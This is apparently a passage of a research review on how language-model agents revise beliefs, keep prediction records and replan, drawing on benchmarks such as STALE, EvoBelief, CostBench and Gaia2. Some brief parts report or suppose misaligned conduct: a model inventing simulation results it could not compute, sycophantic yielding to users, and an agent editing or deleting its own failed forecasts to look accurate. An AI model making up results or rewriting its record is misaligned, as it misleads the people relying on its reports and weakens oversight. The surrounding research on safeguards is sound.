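After a few experiments, five models that answered without reasoning were badly wrong. By the end, each gave the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. Three of them could also reason step by step before answering, and when they did, their divergence from the ideal agent was close to zero. One of the three, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal agent throughout, including in its choice of experiments, though with six experiments and six turns it had little room to choose badly.

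In a harder version, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the usual method is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method, but without a way to run code it made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

These results suggest that models may fail elsewhere because they update well on evidence they are given but poorly on evidence they have to seek or recognise as relevant. In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues found that most models improved when past cases stayed in view, which fits this explanation.

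### Evidence the agent has to look for

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models with web search notice recent deaths and departures from office. The events took place between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each event had a direct and an indirect question. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to an anthology, and a model failed if it recommended Hoare. Phukan and colleagues used an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three trial answers without search, to make sure that the person was an obvious choice.

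Six models ran at high reasoning effort with their providers' search tools. They correctly answered 86% to 100% of the direct questions about deaths. On the indirect questions, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 8 points for GPT-5.4 to 51.5 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. For departures from office, the median drop was 15 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change routinely.

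Phukan and colleagues also ran all eight of their models with a common search tool to examine every search. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least 75% of the failures on questions about deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 23% of these questions, but it answered 78% correctly when it searched at least twice. Raising the effort from low to high reduced failures without such a search by 28.9 points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points, so extra reasoning helped mainly by leading models to search.

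These results fit the explanation well. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because a search can return other names that replace Hoare on the list without revealing the death, and the benchmark would count that as a success.

Telling an agent to check everything doesn't fully solve the problem. Each replacement needs its own checks, and an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a safari reserve that is open as usual even though a drought has driven the animals away. An agent that checked only the opening hours would still recommend it.

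### Evidence the agent has to recognise

An agent can also have new evidence and fail to notice that it affects an old belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later having broken a leg. The model receives the conversation history, which can be as long as a novel, and answers three separate questions. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work, another is an open request for a commuting plan, and the last assumes the user still cycles, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan.

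The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly as follows.

| Question | New remark about the same fact, such as a new home | New remark about a related fact, such as a broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% |
| Open request | 71% | 55% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |

The direct question names the belief that needs checking, so the explanation fits the lower scores on open requests. It doesn't account for the much larger drop on the last kind of request, where the model had the same evidence but went along with the user's mistake. Naming the belief wasn't always enough, since GPT-5.4 got only 35% and 9% of the direct questions right.

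Chao and colleagues also tested systems that store selected memories and retrieve them later. The best existing one, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56% of those wrongly. Part of the problem was that when LightMem stored the new remark, it found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating. Chao and colleagues then built a system that decides which old memories to retire as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, though it reached only 32% and 43% on open requests.

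*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simulated office work in which evidence arrives in stages. Its 12 scenarios contain 337 rounds of questions and 45 updates. Each includes 200 to 400 messages and several documents that partly contradict one another. For example, a message may report a four-minute outage while the monitoring log shows 47 minutes, and a later audit may reveal that the repair was incomplete. Some questions require the agent to pick exactly the right statements from a list of seven to nine. For others, a program checks the agent's work against the files.

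GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate, 78.3%, and GLM-4.7-Flash the lowest, 54.1%. The software around the model mattered almost as much, since GPT-5.5's rate fell to 59.3% when it ran in Claude Code instead of OpenClaw. These totals don't measure belief revision alone, because agents also lose points for using the wrong format or forgetting a user's preferences.

In the error analysis, failures clustered around updates that forced the agent to reinterpret an earlier claim, for instance by distinguishing partial from full repayment. They did not build up steadily as more updates arrived, and agents reliably handled updates that only added to earlier information. Ji and colleagues conclude that the design of an update matters more than the number of updates, but their evidence is ten case studies, and they did not vary the number of updates while keeping difficulty the same. The pattern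 still fits the idea that models struggle to recognise what new evidence implies.

### Failures with the evidence in plain view

Models still failed in other experiments that removed the need to search or to infer relevance. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. When the list held the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer repeated the obsolete fact.

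However, the obsolete facts often matched common knowledge. One list first gave the true author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, Pierre Beaumarchais, and then replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may have relied on what they had learned in training instead of the newer facts. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names to separate the two causes.

Models make a different kind of error when the support for an answer is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. After the model chooses B, the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In matched examples, another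 candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

All ten models got the first question right. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but 46.7% when it should stay the same. The models were also less accurate when the answer should stay the same on two of three harder tests, both of which used written logic problems. On the third, which required keeping track of changing situations, they were less accurate when the answer should change.

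Some models apparently treated the loss of priority as making the candidate ineligible. Their written reasoning compared only the other two. Repeating the question may also have implied that the first answer was wrong. Repeating it after withdrawing something irrelevant would help separate these causes.

Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by 8.6 points in the candidate task, but by an average of only 3.2 points across all four tests. Training on the candidate task raised accuracy on that task's unchanged answers to about 99% or higher for all five models, but added only 2 to 6 points on the other tests. The models may therefore have learned the pattern of this task more than how to weigh remaining evidence in general.

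Agents also overlook the results of their own actions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. One agent saw a knife on a table and then wrote that it still needed to find one. Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases and measured what the agents believed at three moments. They added a yes-or-no question to the record of events and compared how strongly the model favoured each answer, after correcting for the bias it showed without the record.

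The agents had no clear belief about the fact in question before acting, but they had a strong, wrong one by the time they had acted and not yet seen the result. Seeing the result weakened it only slightly. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the record, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks. The description may have included information beyond what the agents had overlooked, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the belief.

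Their remedy has the agent write an estimate of what its last action should have done, verify it against the observation, and update its summary of the situation before acting again. Success rates rose in all three simulations they tried. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, a prompted DeepSeek V3.2 agent improved from 47.6% to 49.8%, and a much smaller model trained with rewards improved from 70.8% to 79.1%. But according to the method's formula, the model already has the observation when it writes its estimate, so the estimate isn't a forecast in Dawid's sense. The gains could come simply from keeping an up-to-date summary.

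These three studies count against the simple form of the explanation, since the models were given the relevant evidence. But many of the failures came from small models or models that answered without reasoning. Poikarayil and colleagues, for example, switched off Qwen3's reasoning. When Park and colleagues let their models write a brief reason first, accuracy on the unchanged answers rose from 46.7% to 74.5%. Filbry and colleagues found a similar improvement with reasoning. The explanation might therefore still hold for models that reason before they answer.

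### Large models that overreact

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of laboratory decisions, is a stricter test because it used large models with reasoning switched on. Five models searched for the best results in seven chemical and biological datasets. In one dataset, a model could test 50 of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions, in batches of five, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to belong to the best combination.

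Akke and colleagues then checked whether the beliefs moved as a rational agent's would. If an agent expects the next results to lower its confidence from 80% to 60% on average, it should already be at 60%. Its expected next belief must therefore equal its present one:

E[pₜ₊₁ | data so far] = pₜ

An agent has been overreacting if its high beliefs tend to fall afterwards and its low ones tend to rise, and it is entrenched in its earlier opinions if the high ones tend to rise further and the low ones to fall further. Measurement error can look like overreaction, because a lower reading usually follows one that was too high by chance. Akke and colleagues corrected for this.

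They found that all five models overreacted and none showed entrenchment. The result was the same when they replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as types of car and bird, so that the models could not use their knowledge of chemistry. This doesn't necessarily conflict with belief inertia. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which an agent had ignored an observation, so their measurements can't show how models respond to evidence in general.

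The models in the laboratory study were also poor at choosing which evidence to collect, as the explanation predicts. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time, but mostly chose combinations close to ones they had already seen. When Akke and colleagues hid the past results and let the models use them only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely, but their results did not clearly improve. No version of the models beat the best statistical method on average.

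The overreaction shows that giving a reasoning model the evidence isn't enough to make it update accurately. In ProteinWorld, the model had the exact probability of each result under each hypothesis. In the laboratory task, it had to judge how much a few measurements revealed about hundreds or thousands of untested combinations. Agents that forecast from the news or guess an opponent's plans have to make the same kind of judgement. The combined evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that reasoning models can update accurately when it's clear which evidence matters and how strong it is, but are much less reliable when they have to work out either for themselves.

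### When a belief should stay the same

An agent can also change its beliefs without new evidence, for example by giving in to a user who keeps insisting, which is a form of sycophancy. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests how well a model tracks a user's opinions, using 2,400 scripted series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user changes an opinion because of new evidence. In others, the conversation leans towards a different opinion but offers no evidence for it. After each session, the model estimates the user's opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the benchmark only covers the user's opinions, it can't show whether a model would give up its own beliefs under pressure.

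One of its measures is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moves noticeably, minus the share of sessions without evidence in which it does. A model whose estimate moves in 90% of sessions with new evidence and 27% of those without scores 0.63, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when it could look up earlier sessions. GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.19. These models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

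Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off between following real changes of opinion and resisting false ones, but the evidence for a general trade-off is weak. GPT-4o was the best at following real changes and had one of the lowest scores for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at resisting it. Across the seven models, however, those that followed real changes better also tended to resist drift better, with GPT-4o as the main exception. The drift score is also flawed, because a model loses no points in a session where the user's recorded opinion stays exactly the same, however much the model's estimate moves.

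Like false alarms, this kind of error shows up only in cases where the belief should stay the same. In Park and colleagues' candidate task, Qwen3-14B was right 100% of the time when the answer should change but 17.1% of the time when it should stay the same. Every ClawArena scenario includes one point on which the sources agree despite different wording, so an agent that treats every difference in wording as a contradiction loses marks.

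BlindToChange and STALE would benefit from similar controls. In BlindToChange, an agent could avoid many of the dead candidates without checking anything if it never recommended anyone over 80. Adding requests where the obvious candidate is still alive would reveal this shortcut. In STALE, every scenario contains a remark that makes an old belief false. Adding remarks that only seem to do this, such as a cyclist mentioning that they bought a car for weekend trips, would show how often a system discards a memory that is still correct.

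## Agents that keep a record of their failed predictions

When the shop's agent raises its estimate of the late rate from 10% to 40%, it can overwrite the old figure or keep both. An old forecast is useful only if the agent wrote it down before acting, with its conditions and confidence, and added the outcome afterwards. A full record of the shop's forecast might look like this.

| Entry | When written | In the shop |
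|---|---|---|
| Condition | Before acting | Ordinary orders from the usual supplier |
| Prediction | Before acting | 10% arrive late |
| Confidence | Before acting | 95% |
| Grounds | Before acting | The supplier's past deliveries |
| What would count against it | Before acting | The CUSUM score reaches 4.6 |
| Decisions that rely on it | As the agent makes them | The size of the reserve, two standing orders |
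| Outcome | Afterwards | Alarm at the ninth delivery, with five of the nine late |
| Replacement | Afterwards | About 40% arrive late |

Published designs have similar entries. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), for example, describes a forecasting agent that regularly saves its current prediction, the reasons for and against it, the sources of its evidence and any unresolved concerns.

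### Why keep a forecast that failed

One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in people in the 1970s. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) describes similar behaviour in language-model agents that wrote programs to find patterns in DNA. When the prompt only told them to follow the scientific method, the agents wrote hypotheses after seeing the results, skipped predictions or explained away surprises. Smith then made them save a numerical prediction to a file before writing any code. Sequential scoring also depends on predictions being made before the results are known.

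A second reason is that the old conditions may return. If the supplier goes back to its first haulier, an agent that kept the 10% model can test for it directly. With a threshold of 4.6, CUSUM would need about 20 deliveries to detect the return, whereas an agent that had deleted the model would have to search over every possible late rate. *PreAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that repeat tasks on a computer. Each stored step includes a check of what the screen should look like. The agent continues without calling the language model if the screen matches, and otherwise reasons afresh and adds a new branch to the stored procedure.

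The record also shows which decisions relied on the error, such as the standing orders that assumed 10%. Software that tracks beliefs in this way began with Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979. The system stores each belief with its justifications, and a belief is "in" while at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system rechecks everything that depended on it. It keeps the old belief and its justifications, so it can bring the belief back in without deriving it again.

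Such a system would handle the retracted magazine ranking correctly, because the supplier's low prices would still justify the choice. But Doyle's system marks each belief as either in or out, without probabilities, and it can trace only the justifications it was given, whereas a language model often acts on assumptions it never wrote down.

*PACMI* (2026) describes a similar, more recent system for agents with long-term memory. The system links memories in a graph of dependencies, and when new evidence replaces one memory, it passes the change on to the memories that depend on it. This addresses the failure that Chao and colleagues found, in which a model doesn't infer that someone with a broken leg can no longer cycle to work. The system can also keep outdated memories as history while excluding them from current decisions.

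### How EvoBelief tests and withdraws a rule

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most complete recent example. It illustrates its approach with an agent that has to make a compound called X. The underlying language model predicts that X is stable up to 120 °C, so the agent heats it to 100 °C, and X decomposes. An instruction to "use a lower temperature" would fix this task, but it wouldn't help the agent ship, store or analyse X later.

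EvoBelief compares each outcome with a prediction made before the action. A mismatch, or an unknown that could change the next decision, leads it to form claims of this kind:

C and A ⇒ Y,

meaning that under condition C, action A gives result Y. One surprise can have several explanations. X may have decomposed because of the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel, so EvoBelief can keep all three claims until it has evidence to separate them.

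The agent then waits for an ordinary task to test a claim, or runs an experiment. Before an experiment, it decides which results would support the claim and which would contradict it. For example, heating a fresh sample briefly to 100 °C would distinguish the claim about temperature from the claim about duration. If every rival claim predicts the same result, that result supports none of them. The agent runs an experiment only if at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions.

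The verdict on each test is supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A test is inconclusive if the required condition did not occur or the result was missing or ambiguous. An inconclusive test counts neither for nor against the claim.

A claim can't influence later tasks until it has enough independent support:

trusted only if episodes ≥ τ₁, sets of objects ≥ τ₂ and tests ≥ τ₃.

The thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are fixed before the benchmark runs. For rules that carry over between tasks, EvoBelief requires support from at least two episodes and two sets of objects, so one batch of X that decomposes at 90 °C is not enough. The observation that first suggested a claim can't establish it alone, and at least one supporting case must be independent of any decision the claim influenced. Otherwise, a rule could gain trust from successes it helped cause.

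A rule can lose trust when new evidence contradicts it. Suppose the rule has been extended to a second compound, which then survives 90 °C. EvoBelief first narrows the rule to X. If the remaining evidence no longer meets the thresholds, EvoBelief demotes the rule. A demoted rule stops influencing decisions, but it keeps its evidence and can regain trust. EvoBelief retires a rule only when repeated contradictions leave it with no supporting evidence. It stores the evidence in a ledger that it can add to but not rewrite, and it records each change of status with references to the entries that caused it. When a rule changes an action, EvoBelief records the rule, the prediction or plan that the rule changed, and the result.

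### What EvoBelief achieved

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a control that acted and predicted with the same language model but had no learned rules. ALFWorld, the household simulation, has fixed rules. MiniGrid has a locked door and three keys, and after 20 of 40 episodes a different key starts to open the door, without notice. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Test | Frozen control | EvoBelief |
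|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld with memory of earlier episodes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| ALFWorld with memory of earlier episodes, GPT-5.4 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| MiniGrid, simplest version, before the switch | 48.3 | 83.3 |
| MiniGrid, simplest version, after the switch | 50.0 | 78.3 |
| MiniGrid, two harder versions, before the switch | 2.5 | 63.3 |
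| MiniGrid, two harder versions, after the switch | 0.0 | 75.8 |

The simplest MiniGrid version gives a fairer comparison than the harder ones, which exaggerate the advantage because Wang and colleagues designed them to need a step that the language model doesn't predict. In one of the harder versions, the agent can lift the target box only after closing the door it has just opened and emptying its hands.

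A log from one of the harder versions shows how the agent recovers. It had learned that the blue key opens the door. After the switch, this rule failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief stopped counting the earlier evidence for it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 through experiments and ordinary attempts, and an experiment in episode 26 established that the green key now worked.

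The key changed only once in each run, so the experiment did not test whether records help when an old rule returns. They might help less than expected, because EvoBelief would recognise the blue-key claim but would still need new evidence before relying on the rule again.

In DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific research, Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with three other agents rather than with the frozen control. One task is to find how a crystal's properties determine the frequency at which a reactor starts. In one run, EvoBelief derived a formula from its measurements and predicted 3,309.5 Hz for a crystal it had not yet tried. The reactor started at 3,310 Hz. EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal tasks and 7 of the 12 harder ones. The other agents completed none.

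In a second DiscoveryWorld task, the agent wrongly counted some observations as failed predictions. It had to find which soil nutrients make a seed grow. An early version of EvoBelief found the right rule but completed none of six trial tasks, partly because it retired a correct rule when nothing grew in a patch of soil. Growth also needs a seed, and the agent can't see whether the soil contains one. The revised version counts a missing plant as evidence against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited. It completed 75% of the normal tasks, compared with 50% for the best rival, but with 12 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

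### Recording the steps of a forecast and the answers not chosen

EvoBelief's claims are simple enough for a program to check. A forecast about the stock market usually rests on several judgements, and the final probability doesn't reveal which of them was wrong. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, present AuditForecast, which makes an agent record each step. The agent first calculates a base probability, with a quantitative model if one fits. It then lists factors that the model leaves out, with evidence for each, and gives each factor a multiplier:

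final odds = base odds × m₁ × m₂ × …,

where the odds are p / (1 − p).

In one example, the agent had to predict whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The shares stood at $296.71 overnight, and a standard model of price movements gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock-index futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for Apple's strong results. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of about 19%. The shares closed below $300. A research agent from OpenAI had given a probability of 75% after several paragraphs of prose, without a calculation that anyone could check.

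With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for an agent that searched the web and reasoned in prose. On Kalshi, another prediction market, AuditForecast scored 0.0870 and the other agent scored 0.1028. The markets' own prices scored 0.1494 on Polymarket and 0.1060 on Kalshi. Most of this gain may come from better calculation and searching. In a small test on 37 events, combining the same kind of evidence in prose instead of with the formula raised the score only from 0.0764 to 0.0815.

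The records allowed Cao and colleagues to study the agent's errors. For questions about share prices, a language model reconstructed what had happened and judged each factor. It rated 73% of the directions and 66% of the sizes as correct, and it rated factors as overstated much more often than understated. But the model had access to the outcomes, so its ratings may be affected by hindsight bias. A factor can be a good reason to expect a rise even if the price falls. AuditForecast also doesn't yet use these findings to improve later forecasts.

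An agent can also record the answers it considered but did not choose. If one stage of a task passes only its chosen answer to the next, the next stage may treat a guess as a fact. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes on a list of possible answers, the probability of each, and numbers from the model's internal state that represent the content behind each answer. It then revises the probabilities as new evidence arrives. In one statistics question, the first stage gave a wrong answer a probability of 92% and the right one 5%. After a second derivation and a check, the probability of the right answer rose to 87%.

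On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the first stage of Qwen3-8B got 709 right. The final result depended on what it passed on.

| Information passed on | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 144 | 72 | 781 |
| Short text summary | 169 | 53 | 825 |
| LProp | 182 | 51 | 840 |

Across four sets of questions and two small models, LProp also used an average of 61% fewer tokens than a method that stores its confidence and reasons in words. But it can't recover an answer that was never on the list. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four attempts at each question, LProp corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers. Its internal numbers are also unreadable to people, so they can't show an owner why a forecast failed. The short text summary is readable and did almost as well on the yes-or-no questions.

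### How much the record itself contributes

EvoBelief's results are for a whole system that predicts, experiments, stores rules and plans with them. The full system completed 69.6% of the harder MiniGrid tasks. It completed 57.1% when it ran experiments and learned rules but never carried out a plan based on them, and only 0.4% without experiments. Much of the success therefore came from the exploration that experiments involve.

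Dropping the requirement for independent confirmation made little difference. The agent completed 68.3% of tasks, which Wang and colleagues report as a null result. The same action in the same state of MiniGrid always has the same effect, so one clear test is usually enough. In the shop, a single delivery is weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need statistical tests instead of simple counts. None of their ablations removed only the retired rules' records.

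*CaliMem* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a record on its own. Its agent repeatedly chooses half of a biological dataset, trains a model on it and sees the score. A memory stores the results and the agent's conclusions. In the full system, the agent must also predict each score in advance, give its reasons and name a result that would challenge them. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with an agent that has neither the memory nor the predictions.

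| Addition | Predicting effects of protein variants | Combining batches of cell data |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Prediction only | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Both | +0.98 | +3.36 |

Memory helped on its own, but predictions did little without it. Combining them improved scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that predictions are most useful when the agent has a lasting set of conclusions to correct. These results cover only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two kinds of task, and each score came from a single training run.

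*Improving the Improver* (2026) reports a similar benefit from using past results. An agent working on a program that predicts patients' survival raised its score from 59.11 to 65.38. Without analysis of earlier trials, the program's score reached only 60.15.

Smith, by contrast, tested ten versions of the scientific loop and found that seven did no better than drawing separate programs from the same language model and selecting among them. The full version, which wrote down predictions and compared them with the results, did worse than this sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version saw only the problem, the required interface and the last attempt. Smith concludes that the agents relied on what the model had learned in training rather than learning from their experiments. Records may help more in CaliMem's task because the effect of a data choice on a particular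 model has to be measured, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of task directly.

The evidence so far suggests that keeping past results helps an agent that runs many related trials. The evidence for keeping written predictions is mixed, and no one has tested whether it helps to keep failed predictions after they have been replaced.

### What records cost and how they mislead

A record takes up space in the model's context if the agent has to reread it. Li and colleagues' agent reads its whole memory before every decision, which is practical for 15 trials but not for years of shop orders. EvoBelief avoids this by keeping its ledger outside the prompt and using a program to apply the relevant rules. On the harder MiniGrid tasks, EvoBelief made 98 calls to the language model per episode, compared with 178 for the frozen control, mainly because it finished sooner.

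Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Out-of-date memories clearly harmed only one of the systems in that study.

An agent can record a result accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the agent tried giving rare cell types more weight after filtering out uncertain examples. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853, and the agent recorded that reweighting does not help. It had tested reweighting only with that filter, but the broad conclusion kept it from trying again. An agent should therefore record results separately from interpretations and include the conditions for each. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, a log that contains choices and outcomes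 but no general lessons.

The most serious problem is that the agent may be able to edit its own record. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could change an old forecast after seeing the result, or delete its failures. The designer can prevent this by storing each forecast outside the agent's control before the outcome is known. EvoBelief has a partial safeguard in its append-only ledger, and it uses a program rather than the acting model to determine what counts as evidence. CaliMem fixes each prediction in advance but lets the agent rewrite its conclusions.

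*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and researchers corrected it in the agent's history but not in the simulated world. Agents with the corrected history did 6.43 percentage points worse than agents that could see the original mistake, possibly because an agent treats the history as a list of finished work and doesn't return to a step that looks correct. In the shop, replacing 10% with 40% throughout the old records would have a similar effect, because the standing orders based on 10% would still be in place and nothing in the records would explain them.

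## Experiments that change costs, tools and events during a task

An agent can have accurate beliefs and good records and still follow a plan that no longer makes sense. The goal may be the same, but the price of the next step has gone up, a tool has stopped working, another guest has taken the hotel room, or a deadline has passed while the agent was thinking. Several benchmarks create such events and measure whether the agent finds a new plan.

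### When switching plans is worth it

Suppose the shop's rice has arrived at a port. Sending it by road costs £100, with £40 for the first leg and £60 for the second. Rail costs £105, so the agent chooses the road. When the rice reaches a depot halfway, the haulier raises the price of the second leg to £90. A train from there would cost £70, plus £15 to move the sacks to the station.

Staying on the road now costs £90 and switching costs £85, so the agent should switch. In general, it should switch if

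remaining cost of the old plan − remaining cost of the new plan > cost of switching.

Here switching saves £20 and costs £15. If moving the sacks cost £25, the agent should stay on the road.

The formula leaves out the £40 for the first leg because the shop has already paid it. Counting it can make an agent stay with the road or switch to rail when it shouldn't. One agent might refuse to switch because that would "waste" the £40, although switching saves £5. Another might compare the road's full cost of £130 with the £105 that rail would have cost from the port, and switch even when moving the sacks costs £25. In hindsight the road was the wrong choice, but continuing by road from the depot is then £5 cheaper than switching. The progress bought with the £40 does affect the decision, because the rice is now halfway and a train costs £70 instead of £105.

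### CostBench and the cheapest sequence of tools

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price. To choose a destination, for example, the agent works out the user's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them in several steps and picks one. A basic tool performs one step and costs a random amount between 15 and 25 units. A combined tool performs several consecutive steps in one call and costs as much as the basic tools it replaces, plus or minus a small random amount. The software draws new prices for every task and lists them in the tools' descriptions, and the agent has to find the cheapest sequence.

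In the static mode, nothing changes during the task. A five-step task allows 15 tool sequences and an eight-step task allows 127, because the benchmark excludes the single tool that would complete the whole task. GPT-5 followed the cheapest sequence exactly in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 83.7% and 35.2%. These scores date from November 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

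The changing mode adds four kinds of disruption. The last column shows how much each one changed the cheapest sequence on average, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different sequence).

| Disruption | Does the agent get a message? | Change in the cheapest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool that the agent calls becomes unavailable | Yes | 0.54 |
| The user's preferences change | Yes | 0.30 |
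| The prices of all tools change | No | 0.38 |
| Some combined tools disappear | No | 0.21 |

Price changes lowered the rate of exact matches the most, by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini. An unavailable tool lowered it by only about 5 to 10 points for both models, even though it altered the cheapest sequence more. In the hardest setting with price changes, GPT-5 matched the cheapest sequence 34.9% of the time.

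Qian and colleagues suggest that price changes are harder because the agent must notice them before replanning. But a price change also affects every tool, so the agent has to compare all the remaining sequences again, whereas a ban removes a single tool. Announcing the price changes in some runs would help separate the two explanations. The prompt also tells the agent to check at every step whether costs or availability have changed, so the test only shows whether an agent checks when told to.

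Repeated changes lowered the scores further. On seven-step tasks, Gemini's score fell from about 45% to nearly 10% after three price changes. The drop could come from errors adding up across stages rather than from repeated changes confusing the model, because an exact match requires the right choice at every stage. An agent that chose correctly 56% of the time at each of four stages would also score about 10%.

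In CostBench, a model that misses the cheapest sequence of tools often overspends only slightly. A five-step task costs about 100 units, and the random part of a combined tool's price is usually a fraction of one unit, so all the sensible sequences cost nearly the same. A rule that always took the cheapest tool at each step found the best sequence 10.8% of the time in the static mode, but it overspent by an average of only 0.27 units. GPT-4o overspent by 1.18 units, or 0.23 excluding runs in which it repeated calls or continued after finishing the task. CostBench is therefore a better test of whether a model compares costs carefully than of whether it avoids serious waste.

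Qian and colleagues don't compare total spending once disruptions occur, because a plan can be right when the agent makes it and become expensive after a change, as the road did for the rice. CostBench also charges nothing for switching plans, and the agent keeps everything it has already found.

### Gaia2 and time that passes while the agent thinks

In CostBench, the environment is paused while the agent decides what to do. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) removes this pause. Its tasks take place on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and taxi booking. Its platform, Agents Research Environments (ARE), keeps a clock running while the model generates its response. Events happen at set times or in response to other events, whether or not the agent is ready. In one task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent has to update the calendar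 if the friend suggests another time.

The verifier does not limit how much the agent reads, but it compares every action that changes the environment, such as sending a message or ordering a taxi, with a list that human annotators wrote for each task. The agent must take every required action, with the right content, after the events that it depends on and within any time limit. On 450 runs graded by hand, the verifier agreed with the human grades 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging the runs alone.

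At publication in February 2026, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed. The overall score also includes four other kinds of task.

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Adapting to events | Acting on time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
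| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 25.8 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at everything in the table except acting on time, where its score fell from 5.2% to zero. To find out why, Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models were generating. GPT-5 with high reasoning then completed 34.4% of the time-sensitive tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness explains much of GPT-5's failure, but the model still failed about two thirds of these tasks with the clock stopped. Some tasks need several actions within a short period, and the agent software allowed only one at a time.

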